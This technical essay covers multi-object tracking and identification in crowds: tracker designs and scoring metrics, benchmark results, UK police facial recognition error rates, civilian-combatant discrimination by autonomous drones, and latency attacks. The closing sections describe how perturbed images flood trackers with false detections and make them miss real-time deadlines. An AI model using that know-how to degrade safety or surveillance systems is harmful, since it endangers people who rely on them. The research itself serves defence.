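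A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps both likely assignments until later images can help distinguish them. If a later image shows a badge on one coat that is ten times more likely under the true assignment than the wrong one, the probability of the true assignment rises from 27% to about 79%, and the tracker can correct its history. This delays the decision and takes more computing. Twenty meetings with two plausible outcomes each give more than a million possible histories, so the tracker must delete the least likely ones, and the true one may be among them. An operator who had to act as soon as the tram cleared would still have acted on the wrong person, because the correction came too late.

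Methods based on random finite sets treat all the objects as one set whose size is uncertain. The simplest, the probability hypothesis density (PHD) filter, keeps a map of how many objects to expect in each part of the scene. After the tram, its map would show three people near the right positions but wouldn't identify them, so the filter couldn't swap their identities. That is enough for a camera that measures crowd density, but not for one that follows a suspect. Labelled versions keep track of identities, but they again have to consider competing pairings and delete most of them.

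Published results do not show that the more elaborate families are better at keeping identities. MOTChallenge's *MOT20 Results*, a public ranking on the MOT20 crowd videos, lists a PHD-based tracker with 7,492 identity switches. SORT made 4,470 from the same supplied detections, at a slightly lower overall accuracy. On MOT17, an older set of street scenes, MOTChallenge lists these three:

| Tracker | Family | Recall (%) | Identity switches | Images per second |
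|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | Single best assignment | 59.2 | 784 | 28.6 |
| MOMOT_GLMB | Labelled random finite sets | 58.5 | 1,333 | 0.6 |
| MHT_DAM | Multiple hypotheses | 55.2 | 2,314 | 0.9 |

The multiple-hypothesis tracker dates from 2015 and OC-SORT from 2022, they describe appearance and motion differently, and developers report their own trackers' speeds. These differences make it hard to tell from the comparison how much the handling of competing assignments matters. A good motion model or appearance measure may matter more.

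### How a good score can hide identity switches

Evaluators count identity switches by matching the tracker's output to hand-annotated boxes. *MOT20* (Dendorfer, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) counts a switch whenever a real person matches a different track from the last one they matched. Three commonly used summary scores treat these switches very differently.

Multiple Object Tracking Accuracy (MOTA) adds up three kinds of error over the whole video and compares them with the number of annotated boxes:

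MOTA = 1 − (missed detections + false alarms + identity switches) / annotated boxes

IDF1 measures how much of the time each object has the right identity. The evaluator finds the best one-to-one pairing of whole tracks with real objects across the entire video, and counts a box as correct only if it agrees with that pairing:

IDF1 = 2 × correct boxes / (annotated boxes + boxes the tracker produced)

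Higher Order Tracking Accuracy (HOTA) is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score. The detection score is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. To calculate the association score, evaluators take the track and real object paired in each correct detection and divide the number of images in which the two match by the number in which either appears. They then average these fractions over all correct detections. Evaluators repeat the whole calculation for looser and stricter definitions of a correct box and average the results.

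Suppose two people are in view for 1,000 images and all the boxes are perfectly placed. The table shows how three faults affect the scores.

| What goes wrong | Switches | MOTA (%) | IDF1 (%) | HOTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracks swap halfway and stay swapped | 2 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| The tracks swap, then swap back after 10 images | 4 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| Each person goes undetected in 10% of images, with no swaps | 0 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 90.0 |

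MOTA is highest for the tracker that identifies both people wrongly for half the video, because a missed person lowers the score in every image where they are missed, while a swap lowers it only when it happens. The number of switches is also a poor guide on its own, since four brief errors do less harm here than two permanent ones.

On MOT20, the SUSHI and TransCenter trackers have nearly equal MOTA, 61.6% and 61.0%, but SUSHI made 1,053 identity switches and TransCenter made 4,493. The test videos contain 517,426 annotated boxes, so the 3,440 additional switches lower MOTA by less than 0.7 points. Their IDF1 scores differ much more, at 71.6% and 49.8%. Part of that gap may come from different operating conditions. MOTChallenge lists TransCenter, but not SUSHI, as working image by image, as a live system must, and a tracker that can look at later images has an easier task.

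In *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 trackers on videos filmed from an agile drone, using the same detector's output for each. BoT-SORT and TrackTrack both reached a MOTA of about 66.9%, but BoT-SORT made 1,274 identity switches and had an IDF1 score of 68.8%, while TrackTrack made 256 and scored 74.8%.

In an even starker case, Fu and colleagues gave a tracker the annotated boxes and had it match people by appearance alone. It switched identities 25,725 times and its IDF1 was only 28.2%, but its MOTA was still 86.2%. A buyer who saw only the MOTA would have no reason to suspect that the tracker had lost most identities.

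A tracker can also make few switches because it followed few objects. Dendorfer and colleagues therefore advise considering the number of switches relative to the number of objects recovered. On AIRMOT, a set of drone-swarm videos, the trackers FairMOT and SCT-MOT each made 476 switches, but their MOTA scores were 18.2% and 32.3%.

### Results on crowds, dancers and drone swarms

The main benchmarks make tracking hard in different ways. MOT17 has 14 videos of city scenes, and MOT20 has 8 videos of dense crowds, filmed from above. Dendorfer and colleagues report up to 246 pedestrians per image in MOT20, but the fullest video in their table averages 195, so 246 is probably a peak. CrowdTrack has 33 videos, mostly filmed at eye level, of places such as shopping centres, stations and building sites, where workers wear the same clothes and helmets.

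*DanceTrack*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues, contains 100 videos of group dances in which people dress alike, change places and block one another from view. On average, a video has 9 dancers, compared with 432 people in a MOT20 video. UAVSwarm and AIRMOT show swarms of small, nearly identical drones against cluttered backgrounds.

ByteTrack has results on all six sets. The last column gives the highest HOTA that the named source lists for any tracker.

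| Dataset | ByteTrack MOTA (%) | ByteTrack IDF1 (%) | ByteTrack HOTA (%) | Highest HOTA listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | 80.3 | 77.3 | 63.1 | 64.8, SCOSORT (MOTChallenge) |
| MOT20 | 67.0 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 61.3, FeatureSORT (MOTChallenge) |
| CrowdTrack | 66.7 | not reported | 53.7 | 53.7, ByteTrack (Fu and colleagues) |
| DanceTrack | 89.6 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 63.4, MeMOTR (Fu and colleagues) |
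| UAVSwarm | 65.0 | 76.5 | 60.6 | 69.2, EECTracker (Chu and colleagues) |
| AIRMOT | 24.4 | 25.7 | 23.6 | 26.2, EECTracker (Chu and colleagues) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the trackers use different detectors, trained differently. The MOT20 figures come from trackers that use the detections supplied with the benchmark, and a tracker with a stronger detector could score higher. The same probably applies to the best MOT17 figure. The DanceTrack record comes from a 2025 comparison, so newer trackers may have passed it. The swarm results date from September 2026, but the winning tracker's developers ran that comparison themselves.

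On DanceTrack, ByteTrack has its highest MOTA and one of its lowest HOTA scores. It finds the dancers easily but mixes them up, with a detection score of 71.0% and an association score of 32.1%. To confirm that detection was not the problem, Sun and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with the annotated ones and matched them between images by overlap alone. This method reached an IDF1 of 97.8% on MOT17 but only 63.5% on DanceTrack, even though its MOTA there was 98.7%.

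Trackers show a different weakness on CrowdTrack. All seven that Fu and colleagues tested had a lower MOTA on it than on MOT17, and MOTA generally fell further than HOTA. Fu and colleagues conclude that small and partly hidden people are harder to detect, so better matching would solve only part of the problem.

Scores differ more between the two swarm sets than between any two of the pedestrian sets. EECTracker reached an IDF1 of 90.2% with 54 identity switches on UAVSwarm, but only 31.9% with 400 switches on AIRMOT. AIRMOT's targets are smaller, and Chu and colleagues report that the detector more often responds to them weakly or temporarily misses them, which probably explains much of the difference. A claim that a tracker "handles swarms" is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes how large the drones appear in the image.

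EECTracker handles such gaps by estimating the swarm's shared motion from the drones it can still follow, since drones in a formation tend to move the same way for short periods. It then searches for faint signs of the missing drones where that motion would have taken them. On AIRMOT it reached a MOTA of 36.2%, compared with 32.3% for the next-best tracker, and cut switches from 476 to 400. Without any reliable tracks to start from, it falls back on ordinary detection. It should help less when the drones scatter, since they then share little motion.

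### Whether numbers alone make tracking hard

A crowded scene can be easier to track than one with fewer objects. ByteTrack has a HOTA of 56.4% on MOT20 but 47.7% on the less crowded DanceTrack. MOT20's high camera keeps people from overlapping much. Fu and colleagues found that MOT20 had the highest density of the datasets they compared but the lowest average overlap between boxes. Sun and colleagues add that its pedestrians move regularly and look different from one another.

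Pedersen, Haurum and colleagues (2022), in *MOTCOM*, tested the idea more systematically. They measured three properties of each video:

- **Occlusion** is the average share of each object that something else hides.
- **Erratic motion** is the average error of a constant-velocity prediction, relative to the size of the object.
- **Visual similarity** is the share of close matches in the next image that belong to a different object, when a neural network compares appearance and position.

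MOTCOM is the plain average of the three. Pedersen and colleagues ranked videos from easy to hard by MOTCOM, by density and by number of tracks. They then compared each ranking with one based on how well real trackers performed on the videos, as measured by HOTA. In the table, 0 means an identical order and 1 means the greatest possible disagreement. A random order would score about 0.67 on average for sets of this size.

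| Videos | Density | Number of tracks | MOTCOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 and MOT20 test videos (11), top 30 trackers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| MOTSynth, computer-generated pedestrians (764), one tracker | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

MOTCOM predicted difficulty much better than density or the number of tracks in both tests. Density was hardly better than chance in either test, and the number of tracks was only a modest predictor in the larger one. The first test covers only 11 videos, but the second covers 764 and gives nearly the same result for MOTCOM.

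How much each of the three properties matters depends on the tracker. CenterTrack, the tracker in the MOTSynth test, does not use appearance to match people, and visual similarity was only weakly related to its scores. Occlusion was strongly related to them, since CenterTrack also cannot recover a lost track. For trackers that do rely on appearance, similarity between objects can make appearance a harmful cue. On DanceTrack, Sun and colleagues found that adding appearance to a motion-based tracker lowered its IDF1 from 48.3% to 46.8%.

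Better motion prediction helps when appearance fails. With the same detector, replacing overlap alone with a Kalman filter raised IDF1 on DanceTrack from 36.8% to 48.3%, and a learned motion model raised it to 50.8%. On CrowdTrack with annotated boxes, motion prediction cut identity switches from 7,125 to 1,653. Even objects that move steadily can appear to move erratically when the camera turns or shakes. In the videos that Ye and colleagues filmed from a manoeuvring drone, ByteTrack made 3,136 identity switches, more than twelve times as many as the best tracker, although both used the same detections.

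Higher density can still hurt tracking because it usually increases occlusion, one of the three things MOTCOM measures. The videos also differ in camera height, lighting and behaviour, and these differences can mask the effect of density. For example, the detector that Dendorfer and colleagues trained for MOT20 found 86.5% of people in a video with 46 per image, 59.0% in one with 130 and 64.2% in one with 195. It found only 55.2% in a daytime scene with 96 people per image that was not in its training images. To isolate the effect of density, an experimenter would have to add objects to one scene while keeping everything else the same.

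## How identification errors add up across a crowd

Identification errors add up in the same way as missed detections. Even if crowding does not affect a system's accuracy, more objects give it more chances to make a mistake.

### Small error rates and large numbers

If f is the chance of an error on one object, N is the number of objects and errors are independent, then:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − f)^N

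average number of errors = N × f

With an error rate of 1%, the two figures grow like this:

| Objects | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 |

A system that averages one error per 100 objects makes no errors in about 37% of scenes with 100 objects, one error in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%.

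According to the first formula, a system that must keep the chance of any error below 5% needs an error rate per object below about 1 in 2,000 for 100 objects and about 1 in a million for 50,000. That standard makes sense if a single error could kill someone, but the average number of errors matters more if each one only takes an officer a minute to check.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Police use of live facial recognition is the best-documented case of identification in crowds. A camera films people as they pass, and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. If the best match scores above a threshold, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two faces and decides whether to stop the person.

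Suppose 50,000 people pass the camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software finds 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. It produces 8 true alerts and about 50 false alarms, so about 86% of its alerts are wrong, even though it correctly clears 99.9% of the people who are not on the list.

The share of alerts that are correct, called precision, depends on the base rate, which is the share of people in the crowd who are wanted. Suppose software flags 80% of wanted people and 0.1% of everyone else. In a crowd of 50,000 that includes 10 wanted people, it would produce 8 true alerts and about 50 false alarms. If 500 of the 50,000 were wanted, it would produce 400 true alerts and about 50 false alarms, and only about 11% of its alerts would be wrong. If the 10 wanted people were in a crowd of 200,000, it would produce 8 true alerts and about 200 false alarms.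 Adding bystanders therefore lowers precision even when the software's error rates stay the same.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alarms, because the software compares every face in the crowd with every photograph on the list. With 50,000 faces and 18,000 photographs, it makes 900 million comparisons. Even at a rate of one false match per 100 million comparisons, it would raise about nine false alarms.

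### What a stricter threshold changes

Britain's National Physical Laboratory has measured this trade-off for two police systems using the same footage, as Mansfield (2023) describes in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. In the summer of 2022, about 400 extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras roughly ten times, among the public, at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist that included their photographs, to see how often the software found them, and against a list without them, to see how often it mistook them for someone else. Testers had scanned a badge for every walk, so they knew when the software had missed someone.

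The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for a range of thresholds. The table applies them to the example of 50,000 people, 10 of them wanted, with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 9.4 | 60 |
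| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 9.2 | 26 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 9 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 63 | 83.1% | below 1 in 20,000 | 8.3 | fewer than 2.5 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 removes about 58 false alarms and misses, on average, less than one additional wanted person. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 13% to 78%. The false-alarm rates at high thresholds are uncertain because the laboratory saw only two false alarms at a threshold of 60 and none at 63. It also estimated all of these rates by scaling down results from a watchlist ten times as long.

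The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the official guidance for British forces, warns against focusing so much on finding wanted people that false alarms become unmanageable. A force may still accept more false alarms when missing someone would have very serious consequences. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on the technology, has suggested that officers could lower the threshold during an ongoing terrorist attack, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. Officers would then have more false alarms to check when they had the least time.

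### What the police figures show

Most alerts in early police deployments of facial recognition were wrong. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, South Wales Police received 2,470 alerts, 2,297 of them false, according to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* gives a later count of 2,554 false alerts out of 2,632. About 170,000 people were in the city. Even if all of them had passed a camera once, the BBC's figures would mean one false alarm for every 74 people, so the low base rate of watchlisted people was not the only problem. At the Notting Hill Carnival in London that year, the Metropolitan Police had 95 false alarms and one correct match, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology.

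The software has improved since then. Mansfield reports that earlier versions of the NEC software that both forces use found about 72% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged about one person in 1,000. The version he tested found 89% and wrongly flagged about one in 6,000, even with a longer watchlist.

The latest official figures are lower still. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces, had 10 false alarms and made 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. A rate of one in 6,000 would have produced 500 false alarms. A stricter threshold, shorter watchlists and newer software could all help explain the difference. In 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alarms from more than three million faces "last year". Biometric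 Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* gives another police figure for "last year", 4.2 million faces, and the two may cover different twelve-month periods. The Met had not published its 2026 annual report when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* appeared.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Met used its facial recognition cameras inside the carnival area for the first time and received 214 alerts, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). Officers made 121 arrests and identified 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom they arrested for breaching their conditions. If each of these people triggered one alert, at least 200 of the 214 alerts were correct, compared with one of 96 in 2017.

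Even very low error rates add up. At one false alarm per 250,000 faces, scanning 50,000 people in a day has an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A force that scans three million faces a year should expect about 12, and one that scans 30 million should expect about 120.

### The dispute over the denominator

Police forces and their critics divide the same false alarms by different totals. The College of Policing defines the false-alert rate as a share of everyone who passes the camera. Big Brother Watch divides by the number of alerts. The results can look like descriptions of two different systems:

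| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alarms | False alarms per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 88% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | about 1% or less |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

The Met's 1% is calculated as if each of its 962 arrests followed a separate correct alert. Any correct alerts that did not lead to an arrest would make the share of false alerts smaller.

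The rate per face is the chance that an innocent person who walks past will be wrongly flagged, while the share of alerts that are wrong is the chance that an officer who acts on an alert has the wrong person. Big Brother Watch argues that the rate per face, which the police use, hides failure, because a deployment that scanned 100,000 people and produced 17 false alarms and no correct matches would have an error rate of only 0.017%. The railway trial is close to that case, with the lowest rate per face in the table and a single alert, which was wrong. But one alert is too few to show much about the software's accuracy. Big Brother Watch's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout* treats the trial as evidence that the technology does not make Londoners safer, which is a claim about the deployment's usefulness rather than its accuracy.

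A University of Essex study commissioned by London's Metropolitan Police found that 81% of flagged people were false matches, while the police put their own error rate at about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. Of the 22 alerts that led to a stop, 14 (64%) were wrong. This share is lower than 81% probably because officers dismissed some alerts before approaching anyone.

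Pooling old and new deployments can also mislead. Big Brother Watch calculated in May 2023 that 85% of the Met's matches since 2016 had been false. Its table lists 150 false alarms and 27 correct matches, but 95 of the false alarms came from the 2017 carnival. From January 2022 onwards, the table lists 3 false alarms and 16 correct matches. The group disputes some of those correct matches, because the Met sometimes recorded an alert as true even though the group's observers had seen the person walk on without being checked.

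Neither denominator accounts for wanted people the software missed. The railway trial's single alert could mean that hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past, or that the software missed those who did. If it found 89% of them, as in the laboratory's test of NEC software, three wanted people would almost certainly have triggered at least one alert. It is therefore more likely that hardly anyone on the list walked past, unless the cameras worked much worse in the stations.

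### When errors come together

The average number of errors is N × f whether or not the errors are independent. Independence does affect the chance of at least one error and the chance of many errors at once. The table shows three ways a system could average a 1% error rate with 100 objects in each scene.

| How errors occur | Chance of at least one error | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | less than 1 in 10 million |
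| Only in one scene in 20, at a rate of 20% per object | 5% | 5% |
| On all objects at once or on none | 1% | 1% |

When objects share a cause of error, more scenes pass without any mistake, but the scenes that do have mistakes have many more of them. A drone defence that usually misses one drone in 100 can keep an interceptor in reserve, but that would not be enough on a day when it missed 20.

Objects in one scene share the same light, background and camera angle. During the Cardiff tests, extreme heat made the police cameras malfunction, and staff hurriedly set up a replacement without the usual adjustments. Faces in the new video were smaller and less frontal, and the software found significantly fewer of the people it was searching for. The laboratory restored the earlier accuracy by changing the face detection settings, which shows that one poor setup had caused many of the misses.

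Crowding is another shared cause of errors. Mansfield found that the software recognised 91% of test subjects when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera, and 85% when more did. On the busiest day, it recognised 91% of subjects taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them.

False alarms cluster on particular people. At a threshold of 45, the 2026 test produced 48 false alarms from 27 of the 401 subjects. If the false alarms had been spread at random, they would have involved about 45 people. A person who resembles someone on the watchlist is likely to resemble them on every walk, so ten walks by one person are weaker evidence about the software than one walk each by ten people.

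### Copies of one model share blind spots

If one model confuses two kinds of vehicle, every copy of it will tend to make the same mistake. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study by the American Institute for Defense Analyses, argue that machines with the same design and training will probably have identical failure modes. A whole force could then fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. The classifications from a hundred drones running one model are not independent, so if one drone misidentifies a bus that looks unlike anything in the training images, the others will tend to misidentify it too. The study bases its conclusion on reasoning about how such machines work and does not measure how often these shared failures happen.

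An obvious remedy is to use different models. If two models each miss 11% of wanted people independently, both miss the same person only 1.2% of the time. The benefit is smaller if they have trouble with the same people. The laboratory's two tests give a rare comparison, because NEC's NeoFace and Corsight's Apollo 4 processed the same footage. Each found 89% of the subjects overall, but not on the same days:

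| Deployment in 2022 | NeoFace | Apollo 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 90% | 84% |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 91% | 91% |
| Oxford Street, 16 July (busiest day) | 83% | 85% |
| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 89% | 93% |
| Cardiff, 13 August | 94% | 91% |

On 7 July a second model might have found some of the people Apollo 4 missed. On the busiest day both models did worse than their own averages, and no model can recognise a face hidden behind another person. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance, and the daily rates do not show whether the two models missed the same people.

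The models also raised false alarms disproportionately often for black subjects. At NeoFace's most lenient tested setting, 22 of the 33 people with false alarms were black, although black subjects made only 29% of the walks. With a list of 180,000 photographs and a threshold of 45, Apollo 4 wrongly matched 3.5% of walks by black subjects and 0.1% of those by white subjects. The differences were no longer statistically significant at thresholds of 55 and above for Apollo 4 and at the default of 0.60 and above for NeoFace, where there were very few false alarms to compare.

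In the Met's figures for 2024–25, 8 of the 10 people wrongly flagged were black. The BBC reports that Big Brother Watch called this disturbing, while the Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Which view is right depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if half of them were black, but less than once in 10,000 times if a fifth were.

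A system that uses two models also needs a rule for combining their results. If an alert from either model is enough, the system finds more wanted people but produces the false alarms of both. If both models must agree, false alarms fall, but the system would find only 79% of wanted people if the models were independent and each found 89%.

The models may also contradict each other when there is no time to resolve the disagreement. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), imagines two loitering munitions, drones that search for a target before attacking it, from different manufacturers. One identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank, and the other is equally certain that it is a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a human from deciding, and the drones' batteries are running low. Such disagreements increase with the number of objects. If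 two models each sort 95% of objects correctly into two classes and err independently, they will disagree on 19 of every 200 objects on average.

### Telling civilians from combatants

Facial recognition has a comparatively simple task, because the face in front of the camera either belongs to the person in the watchlist photograph or does not. Testers can put known people in a crowd and count the errors. An officer who receives an alert can compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph and ask the person who they are. Met officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25, and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes.

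There is no equivalent photograph of "a civilian", because whether someone is a combatant depends on what they are doing and which group they belong to, and that can change while their appearance stays the same. A farmer may carry a rifle to protect livestock, and a fighter may have no visible weapon. A camera can help identify uniforms and weapons, but these don't always show whether someone is a combatant.

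Sparrow and colleagues distinguish a system whose picture of the world is wrong from one whose picture is incomplete. Their example of an incomplete picture is a car that brakes poorly on ice because it has no information about temperature, which better reasoning cannot supply. Similarly, a system in a war zone that has only images of people cannot reliably tell a combatant from a non-combatant who looks and moves the same way, however well trained it is. More context, such as hours of earlier observation, may help, but it is hard to collect for every member of a crowd.

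The training and test images have the same problem, because someone must label each person in them as a civilian or a combatant, and a labeller who has only the image may have to guess. A high test score would then show that the software agrees with the labellers, who may have been wrong.

CNAS warns that fully autonomous drones may wrongly judge civilians to be hostile. This is more likely in a crowd where civilians far outnumber combatants. Suppose a market holds 1,000 people, five of them combatants, and a system recognises 90% of combatants and misjudges 1% of civilians. On average it would flag 4.5 combatants and about 10 civilians, so more than two-thirds of the people it flagged would be civilians. These error rates are invented, and real systems would probably do worse. A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians, but to choose one as the laboratory did for faces, engineers would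 need a reliable record of who was a combatant and who was a civilian.

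## How computing time, sensor time and responses run out

A system can find, follow and identify objects correctly and still fail because there are too many of them. Its computer may not finish processing one image before the next arrives, its radar may not have time to measure every object, or it may have fewer interceptors or guards than targets.

### Which stages slow down in a full scene

A camera that records 30 images per second produces one every 33 milliseconds (ms), so the software must process each image within 33 ms to keep up. If it takes 40 ms and processes every image, it steadily falls behind. After ten seconds, 300 images have arrived and it has finished 250, so the newest one must wait two seconds to be processed. If it skips images to stay current, objects move further between the images it does process, which makes them harder to match from one image to the next.

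The detector's neural network takes the same time for an empty street as for a full one, because it performs the same calculations on every image of a given size. The recent detectors YOLOv10 and YOLO26 evaluate 8,400 positions in every 640-by-640-pixel image, according to *TrackFlood*. RT-DETR, a set-prediction detector, always fills 300 slots.

The running time of non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes, depends on the scene. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this time grows with the square of the number of boxes, because the software compares every pair. If each person produces 20 candidate boxes, 5 people produce 100 boxes and 4,950 pairs, while 200 people produce 4,000 boxes and about 8 million pairs.

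A graphics processor compares many pairs at once, so this growth does not appear at first. On the Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, Chen and colleagues found that suppression took about the same time up to a certain number of boxes, and beyond that the time grew with the square of the number of boxes. The number of boxes that survived had much less effect, since keeping all of them took only about twice as long as keeping one.

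A tracker must score the number of tracks times the number of detections in pairings, and the time it takes to find the exact best set of pairings can grow with the cube of whichever number is larger. The table shows this growth when each object has one track and one detection.

| Objects | Pairings to score | Cube of the number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 125 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |
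| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 |

Cubic growth is an upper limit, and an actual tracker's computing time may grow much more slowly. Some parts of tracking, such as predicting each track's position or running a network that describes each detection's appearance, take time only in proportion to the number of tracks or detections. Others take a fixed time. For example, the tracker BoT-SORT can correct for camera movement by comparing whole images, which took about 12 to 21 ms in *TrackFlood*'s tests regardless of how many objects were present.

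False alarms also use up tracking time, and can continue to do so after they disappear. The trackers in *TrackFlood* keep an unmatched track for 30 images by default. If a detector reported 10 false objects in every image, each in a new place, the tracker could accumulate up to 300 false tracks and would have to compare each one with every new detection.

### How many detections a tracker can handle in 33 ms

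Latency attacks change an input to make a system respond more slowly. Studies of these attacks time the same scene with few detections and with many, so they show the effect of the number of detections on speed more clearly than ordinary videos do.

*TrackFlood* slightly altered the pixels of driving images from KITTI so that detectors reported objects that were not there. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for vehicles and robots, detector time stayed within 1% of normal for all three detectors tested, while tracker time rose.

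The standard perturbation in this research changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. At that size, the detector and ByteTrack together took between 1.09 and 1.47 times as long as normal, depending on the detector, and missed no deadlines. OC-SORT, a slower tracker, took up to 2.11 times as long as normal and also missed none.

Larger perturbations produced far more detections. The two YOLO detectors normally report about 6 objects per image in these scenes, and the table shows what happened when they reported between 65 and 238.

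| Detections per image | Detector | ByteTrack slowdown | ByteTrack deadlines missed | OC-SORT slowdown | OC-SORT deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | YOLOv10 | 2.6× | 0% | 4.4× | 17% |
| 88 | YOLO26 | 3.1× | 0% | 5.2× | 69% |
| 98 | YOLO26 | 3.1× | 0% | 5.1× | 72% |
| 238 | YOLOv10 | 6.9× | 62% | 13.5× | 100% |

The last two rows come from a stress test at 32 colour levels, and the first two come from a perturbation half that size. OC-SORT already missed most of its deadlines in one of the first two rows, and a version that also compares appearance missed 77%. *TrackFlood* nonetheless describes the catastrophic failures as confined to the stress test.

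For a system that monitors real crowds, the number of detections matters more than the size of the perturbation. On this computer, ByteTrack could process about 100 detections per image in time but not 238, and OC-SORT was late for some images at 65. These limits are only a rough guide to real crowds because the false detections were spread across the image, whereas real people stand in groups and usually match existing tracks. The times also exclude preparing the image and decoding the detector's output, so a complete system would have less than 33 ms for the two timed stages.

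### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

To guarantee a deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time, the longest a stage can take on any input it may receive. The longest time seen in testing is not enough, because a scene with more objects than any tested could take longer. *TrackFlood* argues that it is unsafe to treat a tracker's timing on ordinary scenes as a fixed upper limit. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey with the same lead author, uses "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proved or established exhaustively. Most of the studies it reviews found slow inputs without showing that no slower ones exist.

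Percentiles can also be misleading. Even if 99% of images meet the deadline, a system processing 30 images per second produces a late result about every three seconds on average. Late results are also likely to cluster, since a scene that is crowded in one image will usually be crowded in the next.

One slow stage does not always make the whole system late. If the stages run one after another, and one of them normally takes a share f of the total time, then slowing that stage by a factor A has this effect:

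total slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

If a detector takes 8 ms and a tracker takes 2 ms, the tracker's share of the total time, f, is 0.2. If the tracker becomes ten times slower, the total rises from 10 to 28 ms and still meets a 33 ms deadline. With a larger detector that takes 24 ms and a tracker that takes 6 ms, f is again 0.2, but the system misses the deadline once the tracker takes more than 9 ms, 1.5 times its normal time.

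Published measurements also show that an attack can slow one stage far more than the whole system. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SlowTrack, that made the tracking stage about 454 times slower on average but the whole camera system only 28 times slower. Even small slowdowns can cause missed deadlines when there is little time to spare. In *TrackFlood*, the standard perturbation slowed YOLOv10 and BoT-SORT by only 14%, yet they missed 12% of deadlines because correcting for camera movement had already used much of the available 33 ms. With a smaller perturbation that slowed them by 1%, they still missed 7%.

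Some systems start detecting objects in the next image while the tracker is still working on the previous one. In these systems, the tracker limits the number of images processed per second only when it takes longer per image than the detector.

### Whether the slowdowns carry over to other hardware

Earlier latency attacks targeted non-maximum suppression (NMS), and Chen and colleagues reported that images took more than ten times as long to process. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) tested four published attacks with an evaluation framework called EVADE and found that they did not produce the claimed slowdowns, that attacks designed for one model did not work on others, and that the delays stayed within what later stages could tolerate.

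The evidence on hardware is indirect. According to Gu and colleagues, the EVADE researchers timed suppression on artificial sets of boxes, rather than timing each attack on each of their seven hardware platforms, and compared the results with time limits of 100 to 500 ms. When suppression ran on a graphics processor, the detectors could not produce enough boxes to exceed those limits. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 could produce enough boxes for suppression to take two seconds, while YOLOv8, which passes on about a third as many, stayed under 500 ms.

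*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) found larger effects. Chen and colleagues' attack multiplied running time by 1.1 to 13.5, even in versions of the detectors optimised for particular hardware.

Converting the slowdowns to milliseconds resolves part of this disagreement. One of Chen and colleagues' detectors normally took about 16 ms per image but about 13 times as long under attack, or roughly 210 ms. That is far too slow for a 33 ms deadline but well within a 500 ms limit. The EVADE result is therefore reassuring about systems that can tolerate a 500 ms delay, but not necessarily about those that must process 30 images per second.

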